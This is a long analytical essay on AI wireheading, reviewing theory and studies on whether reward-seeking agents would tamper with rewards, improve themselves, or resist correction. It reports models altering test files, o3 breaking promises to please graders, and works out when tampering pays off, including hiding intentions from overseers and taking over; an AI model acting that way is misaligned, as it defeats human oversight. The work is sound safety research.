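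A more serious limitation is that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as their argument requires. AIXI might not have. The two-program example shows this if "right" is the action that uses the box and the program containing the box is 10 bits longer than its rival instead of 2. The agent then gives that program a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and it will try going right only if its horizon is longer than 1,024 steps. With a shorter horizon it will go left forever, since left gives the same reward in both programs and the agent never learns anything that could change its choice.

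Once the agent has found it, the box works perfectly from the first step, takes no effort to program and never breaks down. The model therefore assumes ACCESS and most of COST, the two premises that a skeptic and a believer in the intelligence explosion are most likely to disagree about.

The remaining gap, and the most important one for self-improvement, is that AIXI can't get any better at thinking. It has unlimited computation and already chooses the best action that its information allows. It can learn more about its environment, but it never has to choose between tampering and becoming smarter.

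Reward tampering occurs in the AIXI models and self-improvement does not, because the standard framework places the process that chooses actions outside the environment. Orseau called the framework dualist for this reason. AIXI's sensors are part of the environment, so it can predict that a falling anvil will destroy them, and it can also predict what happens if it interferes with its inputs. But its own calculations don't happen anywhere in the world it models, so it can't consider speeding them up, and the framework can't describe self-improvement.

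The self-modifying agents of the companion paper come closer, since they can replace their own code. But that code runs on an ideal device outside the world that can perform any computation instantly. Orseau and Ring argue that such an agent is optimal from the start. If some other program would choose better actions, the agent can work out what that program would do and do the same, so it may never need to modify itself. The Simpleton Gambit gives the agent a reason to modify itself only because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards it for changing. Even then, the change makes the agent less intelligent.

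In both papers, Ring and Orseau mention the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the new version will do better. They say in a footnote to the delusion box paper that this design would not prevent an agent from using the box. That is plausible, since a proof that more reward will follow doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. But their remark leaves open whether the machine would use the box before or after making itself much more capable.

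The skeptic therefore has to add the missing choice to the model, by giving the agent limited abilities and an action that improves them but takes time or reduces reward. Agents in AIXIjs are already limited in one way, since they can sample only a set number of futures before each move. Aslanides found that when this number is very low, even an agent that knows the true environment never finds the dispenser. The experimenter currently sets the number. If the agent could spend time raising it, the result would depend on the layout of the maze. An agent next to the blue tile would have no reason to raise it, but an agent that had to follow a long and difficult route to the tile might have to become a better planner before it could wirehead.

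Later work treats the agent more fully as part of its environment, though for other reasons. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, let the environment carry out all of the agent's computation, so designing an agent means finding the best initial contents for a block of memory. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can change their own goals. A more recent variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following. But Self-AIXI's model of itself covers only its actions and doesn't include how much more capable it could become.

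*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) does consider self-improvement. It starts from a model like Orseau and Ring's and describes an agent that approves a change to itself only if it can prove that the change is, in a certain sense, safe. Such an agent is hard to design. If its rules for reasoning about its successors are too strong, they lead to contradictions, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If the rules are too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good changes, so it would stop improving itself without having tampered with its reward.

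## Which agents would refuse to tamper

AIXI seeks reward by definition, so Ring and Orseau could assume AIM. For any other system, AIM could be false. Engineers might design an agent whose utility function concerns something other than reward, or reward training might produce an agent that has some other goal.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

In the best-known argument that an agent would leave its goal alone, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future versions pursue it too. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that there would be fewer paperclips if it switched to a different goal. It judges the switch by its current goal, so it refuses, however easy the new goal would be to satisfy.

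Tomasik (2014) suggests that whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it scores an action with the utility function it will have afterward or the one it has beforehand. An agent that uses the later function can rewrite it so that the rewriting itself gets the highest possible score, which doesn't work if the agent uses its current function. Tomasik explains in the same way why many people would refuse to enter a machine that made them believe everything was perfect. Suppose a parent's utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her children. The machine would make her happier but leave her children without a parent. She would have no complaints once inside, but she makes the decision with the utility function she has before entering. Tomasik calls his argument speculative and says that experience with real AIs may prove it wrong.

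### Three ways to value the future

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that plan in a certain way. At each step, their agents choose both an ordinary action and the utility function they will use from then on. In the paper's example, a program plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

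Let u be the agent's present utility function and u′ the one it installs. Let π be its present policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and π′ the policy it will follow after the change. An agent with history h that takes action a and then perceives e can value the action in three ways:

Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(hae) + γ · V(hae)]

Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ · V^π(hae)]

Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ · V^π′(hae)]

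E is the expected value, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of all later steps, which the agent calculates the same way. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with their current utility function. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep acting as it does now, while the realistic agent predicts how its modified self will act.

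Suppose the chess program plays one game per step and scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a score of 1 at every step forever is worth 10. The program wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. If it installs the function that always returns 1, it still tries to win the current game, but after that it has no reason to prefer one move to another and wins only 10% of the time.

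| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new function will give every future position the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it overlooks the effect on its own play, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent refuses because, if it made the change, it expects 0.6 wins from the current game and 0.1 from each later one, which comes to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.5.

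Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will only modify itself into versions that act optimally by its original utility function. Hibbard had earlier proved the weaker result that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Under the stronger result, an agent that refuses to change its goal can still improve its abilities by rewriting itself in ways that don't harm that goal, for example to compute faster.

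The proof assumes that the agent's perceptions don't depend on how it has modified itself. The Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption because its environment rewards the agent for modifying itself, and a realistic agent might well do so.

The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it, which is a more serious gap for the question of wireheading. In the chess example, the program's original utility function is the latest reward. According to a footnote in the paper, the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chess software so that it reports high rewards for lost games. If the program can do this immediately, its present utility function gives an endless series of forged 1s a value of 10, compared with 6 for honest play. The realistic agent will therefore tamper with the software and keep its original goal.

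Omohundro's argument therefore only partly rebuts Bach's joke. It gives good reason to think that an AI that wants paperclips won't make itself stop wanting them, but no reason to think that an AI that wants reward will refuse to forge it.

### Goals about the world

Hibbard proposes a utility function that forged observations would not satisfy. He starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on his mental model of the world, not directly on what he sees or hears. If he watches a film, he sees events that aren't happening, but he knows they are make-believe, so his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

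An agent can do the same in two steps. It first finds q, the most probable model of its environment given its history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including states the agent can't observe. The agent weights the utility of each history by its probability.

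Hibbard tests this on a tiny world with three true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them, and it earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at each step one of them has a 1% chance of breaking it. If the agent keeps watching, it can work out the hidden variable almost perfectly. It also has a delusion box that can replace both observations. Using the box would soon make it lose track of the pattern, and its expected utility would drift from nearly 1 toward 0.5, the value of a blind guess. The agent leaves the box alone because its utility depends on matching the hidden variable, which it would get worse at if it fooled itself.

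Hibbard admits that he has shown this only by example. In a deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would also have no reason to keep observing, because it could predict everything. Even then, it would gain nothing from the box, since forged observations don't change the variable that determines its utility.

Specifying the goal is harder because designers have to do it before the agent has learned its model, when they can only describe what the agent should look for. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching.

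### Agents that keep their present reward function

Hibbard's agent receives no reward signal, but engineers can instead keep the signal and change how the agent plans for it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this current-reward-function optimization and traces the idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t the version of the reward function running at that time. A standard agent tries to maximize the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), so it gains if a later version is more generous. A current-reward-function agent at time k maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It scores every future state with the version running at time k, so it gains nothing if a later version is more generous.

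The paper illustrates this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent steps on the tile where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both to +1 and then collects everything.

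Current-reward-function agents leave the switches alone, but they differ in how they treat the user. One type considers that a new reward function would change its later behavior, so it avoids the user, whose correction would stop it from collecting rocks. The other type plans as if its present function would govern everything it does later. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it along the way and it collects diamonds as intended. This second type closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016. The indifference that made that agent accident-prone helps here because it lets people fix their mistakes.

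These results depend on assumptions that a real system might violate. For example, if other agents can read the reward function, an agent might alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also doesn't prevent an agent from feeding its reward function false observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea and calculate reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has added a fake diamond still believes that it is fake. But if the reward function misinterprets those beliefs, the agent can exploit the errors.

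The paper does not turn these principles into practical, scalable algorithms, leaving that to future work. Still, together with Hibbard's example, it shows that a capable agent need not wirehead, so AIM is not a consequence of intelligence.

### A concession from the other side

Some people who expected an intelligence explosion accepted much of what the skeptic says about pure reward maximizers. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say that the advanced AI whose goals they discuss is a future one with a utility function that values states of affairs in the world. They exclude the reinforcement learning agents of their day, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward. Such an agent, they say, might wirehead and might never become superintelligent.

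Muehlhauser and Helm concede that the agent would stop improving, but only because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. That is a lack of ability, which a better design could supply, while the skeptic's argument is that a satisfied agent would have no motivation to improve. Muehlhauser and Helm's footnote gives no reason to expect that a reward maximizer that could model itself would stop improving.

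Setting reward maximizers aside, though, makes the warning depend on AIs having goals about the world. If the AIs people build turn out to want reward, the warning as stated doesn't apply to them.

### If an AI knows a real win from a fake one

The skeptic replies, as in the earlier comparison between chess and safety, that an AI that can tell a real win from a forged one should also be able to tell what people mean by "safe". If alignment is hard anyway, designers will presumably also fail to give the AI a goal precise enough to rule out every way of cheating. The skeptic adds that a machine rewarded for a counter has no reason to prefer what the counter was supposed to measure, so it may cheat even if it understands that it is cheating.

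The formal results support that last point. A realistic agent preserves whatever utility function it has, so if that function refers to the counter, the agent will raise the counter.

An agent that is immune to wireheading can still be badly misaligned, because its utility function may count as a win something its designers did not intend. Suppose a chess program comes to value checkmates against any opponent. It would not edit its record of wins, since that produces no checkmates, but it might play a feeble opponent billions of times, on as many computers as it could get.

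Tomasik thinks that sophisticated AIs would generally avoid wireheading, but that specifying their goals would remain extremely difficult. Even distinguishing humans from inanimate matter takes many common-sense principles that someone would have to program or teach. An agent's tendency to preserve its goals protects it against wireheading, but also makes mistakes in those goals harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist.

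The skeptic still has a point, because if designers can't reliably control what a system ends up wanting, some systems may end up wanting the reward signal. But AIM is then a claim about how often that happens, which the theory of rational agents can't settle.

### The cheapest route that isn't cheating

A revised version of Bach's theorem is meant to apply even to AIs that preserve their goals. According to this "meta-Lebowski" rule, an AI that refuses to hack its reward will still take the easiest route to its goal that it doesn't regard as hacking. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and concludes that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many. Nothing it does can increase the total, so it stops, without having touched its reward signal or deceived its senses.

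One objection is that the AI has no reason to try a trick if it doesn't know what the trick does, and will reject the trick if it knows it is a hack. This is a good objection to any scenario that relies on self-deception, but the paperclip example doesn't. In that example, the AI understands its utility function correctly, but the function was badly written and ranks all actions equally in an infinite universe.

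This makes the meta-Lebowski rule a claim about exploiting a bad measure, not about tampering. Agents often exploit bad measures, but few such exploits would end self-improvement. The infinite universe ends it only because it makes all further effort pointless. A program that has found an easy source of checkmates can still get more of them with faster hardware and better planning. The skeptic would have to show that agents with goals about the world generally find a loophole that satisfies them completely, and the rule gives no reason to expect that.

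### Does reward training produce reward-seekers?

Developers train today's most capable AI systems with rewards instead of writing down a utility function for them. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this training doesn't necessarily make them want reward, and his argument has shaped the debate since.

Turner argues that reward acts on a system during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the button is pressed, the robot is processing information about trash, cans and how to move its arm, so the training strengthens its tendencies to find trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes the training, it has no tendency to pursue the button for its own sake. Omohundro's argument also applies to goals that come from training, so the robot may even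 have a reason to leave the button alone. If it wants trash in cans, it can predict that pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that wants to press buttons, and then the trash would stay on the floor.

The usual reply is that training selects for systems that get high reward, and systems that aim at reward should get the most. Turner answered that training equally favors systems that aim at something that reliably accompanies reward, such as putting trash away. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced animals that want food and sex, and few people organize their lives around leaving as many descendants as possible. Turner's argument was about training methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, so it doesn't cover AIXI, which explicitly searches for the actions that bring the most reward.

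Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument. He had reasoned that a system can't come to value reward early in training because it doesn't yet know that reward exists. But before its reward training begins, a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, and perhaps on many stories about AIs that chase reward. It may therefore begin with thoughts about reward that reward training can strengthen. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously.

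Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trying to please its grader behaves like one trying to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy is trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only each party's preferences, not how any model behaves. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior changes between the two copies to match the grader's supposed preference.

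The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Earlier in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

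A similar trend appeared in neutral choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, how much o3 favored one over the other changed comparatively little across versions. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

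Training that rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that had learned, in training by Redwood Research, to pass coding tests by altering the test files. On one coding-style measure, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. How strongly a model follows its grader evidently depends on the model as well as the training.

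These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, on which reward training leaves a system indifferent to reward. But they come mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. They also measure something weaker than AIM. AIM requires a system for which a forged score would be just as good as an earned one, whereas a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task is still doing the task, and its grader is still judging the work. The promise test doesn't offer the telling choice, which is between a high reward with the task undone and a finished task with no reward.

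The models' written reasoning also shows more attention to reward as training goes on. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reported that o3 increasingly reasoned about how its work would be scored or monitored, even in tests where its reasoning stayed about the same length. In one case it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Later training only partly removed such reasoning. In a test with an impossible coding task, it appeared in 62% of samples late in the reinforcement learning and in 58% for the released model. In a test about falsifying records, it fell from 55% to 3%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or just stopped writing it down.

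Evidence from models' internal representations suggests that thoughts about the grader affect behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 developed an internal representation of its grader. When researchers suppressed this representation during training, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

None of this research establishes why the models care about their graders. A terminal reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake, while an instrumental one pleases the grader to get something else it wants, such as to avoid being retrained. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the reasoning they found may also be hard to classify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations that are at least as likely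 and carry different risks.

Even a terminal reward-seeker might care only about its score on the current task. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's late reasoning was that the model was this kind of agent, "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". Such a system has little reason to fix its reward signal at the maximum forever, and once deployed it may have no reward signal to tamper with.

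The skeptic's argument requires terminal reward-seekers, which want reward for its own sake. If an AI that sought reward only as a means to another goal gained control of its reward signal, its grader could no longer constrain it. It would then pursue that other goal, and greater intelligence might help it succeed.

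## Whether tampering is cheaper than self-improvement and comes first

Suppose an agent wants reward for its own sake and has not yet tampered with anything. The skeptic expects it to gain control of its reward signal before it can greatly improve itself (ACCESS), and to find that tampering yields more reward for the effort than self-improvement does (COST). Ring and Orseau gave their agents a working delusion box from the start, so their results don't show whether either premise is true.

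### What "cheaper" means to a reward maximizer

That a task is "harder", in Bach's word, gives a reward maximizer no reason to avoid it unless someone builds in an aversion to effort. If it could write either a ten-line program or a ten-million-line program in a single step for the same reward, it would be indifferent between them.

Difficulty matters to such an agent only through its effect on reward. A hard task may take longer, which delays the reward, or it may fail, perhaps in a way that ends all future reward. It may also use time or computing power that the agent could have spent earning reward another way. The better option for the agent is the one with the higher expected reward after accounting for these effects, even if it is a long and difficult project.

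Hutter suggested that AIXI would probably resist hacking its reward feedback if the hack was unlikely to help it survive in the long term, much as most people avoid hard drugs. Using Ring and Orseau's delusion box did not put the agent's long-term survival at risk.

Tampering can also be harder than getting reward in ordinary ways. *Without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. If Magma's security is good, Alex may rarely get a chance to tamper, and it may need less time or computation to get reward in more "normal" ways. These would still involve a lot of manipulation, so an AI that avoids tampering because it is too difficult isn't necessarily honest.

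### Tamper now or improve first

Suppose an agent can try to tamper with its reward so that it receives 1 at every step from then on. If it tries now, it has a 60% chance of success, and failure ends all reward, perhaps because its operators notice and switch it off. If it first spends 500 steps improving itself, it earns 0.5 per step during that time and raises its chance of success to 95%. It counts all reward equally up to its horizon and ignores everything after that.

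| Horizon | Tamper now | Improve first, then tamper | Never tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 steps | 360 | 345 | 300 |
| 10,000 steps | 6,000 | 9,275 | 5,000 |

Over 10,000 steps, improving first brings a reward of 250 during the preparation and then a 95% chance of 9,500, for an expected total of 9,275. Tampering immediately has an expected total of 6,000. Over 600 steps, only 100 steps remain after the preparation, so improving first brings an expected 250 + 95 = 345, and the agent does better by tampering immediately. The agent loses the same amount of expected reward by delaying in both cases, but a better chance of success adds more when the forged reward would last longer.

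More generally, let p be the chance of success now and q the higher chance after T steps of improvement, with a reward of r per step in the meantime. An agent with a horizon of N steps, longer than T, should improve first if

rT + q(N − T) > pN

N > T(q − r)/(q − p)

In the example, the threshold is 500 × 0.45/0.35, or about 643 steps. If the agent's horizon is longer than that, wanting to wirehead gives it a reason to improve itself, which is the opposite of what the skeptic expects.

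The result depends on the agent's initial chance of success and on how much reward it loses if it fails. If the agent already had a 94% chance of success, the threshold would rise to 22,500 steps, because improving would gain it little. If a failed attempt lost it only one step's reward, the agent could keep trying and would succeed in fewer than two attempts on average, so it would have no reason to spend 500 steps preparing.

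Heavy discounting, like a short horizon, favors tampering now. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed horizon, tampering now is worth 60 and improving first is worth about 50. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 600 and about 773. The agent in the earlier example improved first despite a factor of 0.99, but its preparation took only ten steps. A reward-seeker that cares only about its score on the current task, as some people took o3 to be, would rarely have a long enough horizon to make preparation worthwhile.

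Even an agent that improves itself first may not improve much. With 9,500 steps left and a 95% chance of tampering successfully, it would accept up to 775 more steps of delay to raise that chance to 99%. With 9,000 steps left, it would accept only about 160 to go from 99% to 99.9%. It stops improving once tampering is nearly safe, so the skeptic can accept the calculation and still deny that an intelligence explosion would follow.

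How capable an agent must be before tampering is nearly safe depends on the risks it faces. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent maximizing reward over the very long term would expect people to switch it off if they discovered the tampering, so it would hide its intentions and gather power until it had a workable plan to take over. Overpowering humanity would require it to be very capable. But this argument assumes that the agent cares about the long term and faces a serious risk of discovery. An agent that could forge its reward unnoticed throughout the period it cares about would have no reason to wait.

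### The case for a safety valve

An agent can choose between tampering with its reward and improving itself only if it can do both. According to the safety-valve thesis, which David Manheim proposed in 2019, it learns to tamper first. To become superintelligent, a system would have to pass through many lower levels of ability without finding an easy way to get reward. Such a shortcut wouldn't require direct access to where the reward is stored.

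A single success might be enough to make tampering persist. In the Magma example from *Without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, if Alex tampers even as an experiment, the high reward immediately strengthens whatever led it to try. People might penalize the tampering if they discovered it, but the paper warns that a later penalty may not reverse the effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise expects that an agent won't be inclined to stop once it has found an easy way to get high reward.

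Training could also stall regardless of what the agent wants. If the news summarizer makes its grader return 1 for everything, good and bad summaries earn the same reward, and the program stops getting better at summarizing. This is probably the best argument for the safety valve, because it applies even if the system doesn't understand its situation or plan ahead.

The safety valve works best for weak systems, though. Tomasik thinks that simple reinforcement learners are too limited to plan wireheading but might stumble into something like it. His example is a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. (Strictly, the robot is exploiting its measure of success, since its sensor still works correctly.) Such a robot would get stuck and accomplish little, but its designers would learn from the failure what to fix in the next one. To prevent an intelligence explosion, the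 safety valve has to keep stopping systems as they become more capable.

### Where the reward is computed

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the mechanism that provides reward lies outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't tamper with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that in practice, the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the computer is part of the world where a general-purpose agent acts. Everitt and colleagues note that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer.

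The ability needed to reach that number varies widely. When a model grades its own work, as in the training that Africa and Ting study, ACCESS is easy to satisfy because the model can raise its score just by writing a higher grade. Tampering is harder if the agent's actions don't affect the place where the reward is computed, as when developers collect data first and train on it later. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to this kind of training in some form, but they don't work out the details.

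Limiting an agent to a few simple actions doesn't reliably prevent tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could therefore, in principle, set its own score using only the game's controls. A weak agent would be unlikely to find the sequence by chance, since it would presumably get no reward for completing only half of it.

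An AI may also gain access to its reward too late for the safety valve to work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes that an AI would have no chance to tamper during training, when people are watching it closely, and would recognize the possibility only later. It compares the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and grows into a grizzly strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. Just as the cub doesn't have to want to grow, an AI doesn't need a motive to improve itself for developers to make it more capable, and it may first get access to its reward after most of that growth. The assumption that an AI can't tamper during training looks less secure for models that can change the tests that grade them while they are still being trained.

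### What the agent has to know

An agent that can change its reward still has to discover that it can. It might do so by accident, by learning a sequence of actions that changes its reward without understanding why the sequence works. Everitt and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that "competence often precedes comprehension". According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reward hacks used to be mostly accidents of this sort, but recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and set out to exploit the evaluation.

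An agent could also work out that it can tamper with its reward before it has ever done so. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that gets a large reward whenever people are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent.

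But to act on this idea, an AI has to predict that an untested method will work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that this requires an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning, and that AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems with AI research skills. An AI would use much the same skills to design a better AI. If an agent has to foresee tampering rather than discover it by accident, it may gain both abilities at about the same time, with no general reason to expect tampering first.

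Whether tampering or self-improvement comes first may then depend on what people let the system do. A company might ask an AI to write training code for other models while keeping the AI's own reward on a computer it can't reach. In the 2019 discussion of Manheim's thesis, one commenter imagined an AI that could write programs on another computer before it could modify itself, and used this ability to build a second AI to serve its goal. In that case, the AI creates a successor before it gains access to its own reward.

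### Whether better security raises the threshold

Manheim worried that safety researchers would remove this safeguard by making rewards harder to hack, although he called this the most speculative part of his argument. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that Manheim's claim about systems still in training made more sense than Bach's original theorem, but he doubted that safety researchers could preserve the safeguard by leaving rewards easy to hack. He reasoned that developers want AIs that do something besides collect forged reward, so they will secure any channel their systems exploit. He didn't expect this work to slow developers down much.

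Every channel that developers close raises the ability a system needs to tamper. Manheim thought this had a limit, because it is easy to build a system that its own designer can't break but much harder to build one that nobody else can break. He concluded that an AI would probably need no more than "mild" superintelligence to break the best protection people could devise. But self-improvement may be well under way by then, so his conclusion does little to support the skeptic's claim that tampering would come first.

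Yampolskiy notes that a system with no access to its own reward function may be less capable than an unrestricted one. This could help the skeptic, because protection might then slow progress as well as delay tampering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a more active defense, replacing the fixed reward function with a second agent that looks for cases where the first has earned a high reward for something people would rate poorly. The second agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the one it checks. If that is right, developers would have to keep improving the checker as the AI it checks becomes more capable, so preventing wireheading would itself require more capable AI.

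Security that stops weak agents but not strong ones also gives a reward-seeker with a long horizon more reason to improve itself before tampering. Suppose that in the earlier example, better security cuts the present agent's chance of success from 60% to 30%, but the improved agent's only from 95% to 90%. Tampering immediately is now worth 0.3 per step, less than the 0.5 from ordinary work. Over 10,000 steps, improving first is still worth 8,800, compared with 5,000 for never tampering. To make ordinary work the best option, developers would have to keep even the improved agent's chance of success below 50%.

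Developers could also increase the reward for ordinary work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-seeking AI to a dog. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less inclined to help if the trainer can't see what it is doing or if it has found spilled food. Developers who can't check an AI's work are in a similar position, so they may do better to keep the AI satisfied. If the agent in the original example received 0.96 per step for ordinary work, it would have no reason to take a 95% chance of getting 1. But if it later became capable enough to succeed at tampering 99% of the time, tampering would again offer the higher expected reward.

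## What an agent does once it controls its reward

Suppose the tampering works, and an agent now receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does. According to REST, it has no use for greater capability. The reward can't rise, but it could stop if people restored the old grader or switched the machine off, or if the power failed. Whether the agent rests depends on how much it would lose if the reward stopped, and on whether it could do anything to prevent that.

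### A reward maximizer that can die

Ring and Orseau first gave the delusion box to agents that were immortal and had nothing to lose by using it. In the second half of their paper, the agent still chooses the code it intends to run next, but the environment can read and rewrite that code.

They compare the reward maximizer with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They argue that the two behave identically in a special case with two conditions:

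- The only program that can replace the agent is a simpleton that sets the box to output 0, so the reward is 0 as well.
- The agent can forge its reward while the box still passes on everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward.

The argument has four steps:

1. Both agents count the next m steps equally, so they will behave the same way if their utilities always match.
2. While its code is intact, the optimal reward maximizer sets the box to give a reward of 1, since an agent that received less would not be optimal. Intact code therefore means a reward of 1.
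3. If its code is not intact, the simpleton is running and the reward is 0. A reward of 1 therefore means intact code.
4. The reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function.

Under the second condition, the agent can keep watching for danger, unlike the drug user in Ring and Orseau's comparison. Their other self-deceiving agents find this harder. The goal-seeker has to replace what it sees, so it might make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker faces a "cruel dilemma", because it can't learn about dangers without making prediction errors.

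The equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way, but they don't prove it. Step 3 also depends on the simpleton receiving no reward. If the replacement program kept the forged reward at 1, the survival agent would still resist the replacement, but the reward maximizer would accept it, as in the Simpleton Gambit.

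An agent that wants to survive doesn't necessarily want to become more capable. Ring and Orseau expect a survival agent to explore as far as it safely can, since knowing its environment helps it avoid danger. But they describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. A wireheaded agent might therefore be timid, and improve itself only if it expected improvement to make it safer.

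### What protection is worth

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and has a chance h of permanently losing the signal at each step. After k steps, it still has the signal with probability (1 − h)^k, and its discount factor γ gives that step's reward a weight of γ^k. Adding up all the steps gives the value of its future:

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

| Discount factor | h = 0.01 | h = 0.0001 | No risk |
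|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9999 | 99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |

The patient agent in the first row gains a lot by cutting its risk from 1% to 0.01%. Suppose the work takes 100 steps, during which the agent receives no reward and still runs the 1% risk at every step. It has only a 37% chance of getting through those steps with its signal intact, but the plan is worth about 1,800, compared with 99 for doing nothing. It would accept up to 386 unrewarded steps, while the impatient agent in the second row would accept none.

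A wireheaded agent may lose no reward while it works on protection, because the forged reward arrives whatever it does. Protection would then be worth something even to the impatient agent, but very little. If the work took 100 steps to have any effect, protection would add less than a hundred-thousandth of one step's reward, and even a tiny risk from the work itself would outweigh that. This agent comes close to satisfying REST.

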